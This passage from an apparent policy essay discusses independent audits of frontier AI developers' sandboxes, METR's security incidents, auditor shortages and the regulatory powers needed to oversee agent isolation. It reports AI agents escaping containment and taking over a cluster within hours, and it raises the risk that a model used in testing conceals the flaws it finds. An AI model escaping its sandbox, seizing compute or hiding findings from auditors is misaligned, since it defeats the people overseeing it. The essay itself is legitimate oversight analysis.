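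There are only a handful of frontier developers, so assigning auditors at random would be less random than it was among hundreds of factories, but a common fund would still work. Illinois already charges large developers a share of the cost of running its law, and it could collect audit fees the same way and pick the auditor itself. Developers would object to being unable to refuse an auditor who also works for a rival, so they would need a right to challenge an appointment over a specific conflict of interest.

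### Secrets, and auditors with weak security

An auditor who visits several developers could carry secrets between them, even without meaning to. Audit firms can take the on-site precautions used in METR's pilot at OpenAI and also keep separate teams for competing clients, though separate teams require more specialists than most evaluators have.

An auditor's own systems may be an easier target than the systems it audits. METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents. In one, in March, a researcher ran agents on a personal cloud machine behind a web application whose login check could fail and leave the machine open. An attacker stole a key for using publicly available models and used about $600,000 in credits over three weeks. METR didn't notice because its evaluations normally use very large amounts of computing, the credits were free, and the key had no spending limit.

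In May, attackers spent weeks probing METR's public systems, apparently hoping to reach frontier models. Meanwhile, METR had mistakenly exposed a database that was meant to contain only results from non-sensitive models but also held some sensitive model data. An outside researcher reported the flaw. METR had already taken the service down once, early in the attack, and restored it a few days later without noticing the problem. METR believes nobody accessed sensitive information in either incident.

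METR deserves credit for publishing this, and its mistakes resemble those of the companies it assesses. It already held a SOC 2 Type 1 certification, and has since hired a security lead, separated its public applications from its internal systems and shortened the life of its credentials. An infrastructure auditor would need even stronger protection, because a list of ways to escape a developer's sandbox is worth more to an attacker than some free credits. It would be safest for the auditor to leave that list on the developer's premises and take away only the conclusions.

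### Too few people, and findings that go unfixed

In March 2026, one person from METR spent three weeks testing Anthropic's monitoring of its internal agents and found several new vulnerabilities. A single specialist can evidently achieve a lot, but few people have the skills, and they are in demand everywhere, including at developers that can pay them more. Rules against auditing a recent employer further reduce the number who are eligible.

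Cloud companies employ many engineers who know how to isolate hostile customers from one another, and these engineers could learn what is different about isolating AI agents. Auditors could also have AI agents do much of the testing, as OpenAI's red team does. But the best agents for this belong to the developers, and an auditor who uses OpenAI's model to attack OpenAI's sandbox has to check whether the model is concealing what it finds. Auditors can save the most effort by starting with the few environments where highly capable models run with safeguards off.

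The Illinois auditor recommends improvements, but the developer has no direct duty to adopt them. The attorney general could sue if the report showed that the developer had broken a commitment in its framework, but a dangerous design that violated no commitment could stay in place. A better rule would set a deadline for the developer to fix each serious problem the auditor finds or explain publicly why it won't. The auditor would then return to check the fixes, which neither METR nor Redwood did after their pilot at OpenAI.

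### The minimum powers

Effective oversight of isolation needs at least five powers. Only part of the opposition in the table is on record, and the entries marked "probably" are inferred from each party's interests.

| Power | Who could hold it | Who opposes it, and why |
|---|---|---|
| Obtain records, see live systems, question staff, and order the developer to preserve evidence | A regulator, and auditors acting for it | OpenAI limits its assessors' contact with staff; developers fear leaks and lawsuits |
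| Test the boundary, including from a compromised host | The auditor | Developers probably would, because tests delay research and reveal weaknesses |
| Publish the findings and tell readers when a redaction matters | The auditor | OpenAI has kept control over what some assessors publish; developers want to protect secrets and their reputation |
| Require a repair by a deadline and check it | A regulator | Developers probably would, because outsiders may misjudge what is urgent |
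| Keep a dangerous run or environment stopped | A regulator, subject to a quick appeal | Developers probably would, because a long pause is costly and helps competitors |

Levi and colleagues report that the Trump administration has opposed any state law that regulates AI developers. It would therefore probably resist giving a state any of the five powers. Companies reasonably object to having to satisfy different rules in several states. Illinois partly addresses this objection by letting developers comply with an equivalent federal law instead, if that law also requires independent audits, but Congress has not passed one.

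The power to stop a run is the most contentious. *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch*, published by Rep. Lieu's office in August 2026, argued for a way to shut down models that escape. An official with a kill switch could not have reacted in time on 19 July, when agents took over a cluster within hours. The developer has to stop a run itself, preferably automatically, and the law could require it to have a tested way of doing so.

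A regulator would be more useful in deciding when a run may start again. A rule requiring an independent engineer to test the rebuilt environment before OpenAI's restart on 7 July would have delayed the company's research by some days or weeks. The engineer might have missed the unknown flaw in the store, but would have had good reason to ask why a sandbox that was supposed to be offline depended on a connected service. To limit the burden on research, the law could require that an order delaying a restart cover only the affected environment and expire unless the regulator gives reasons for extending it.
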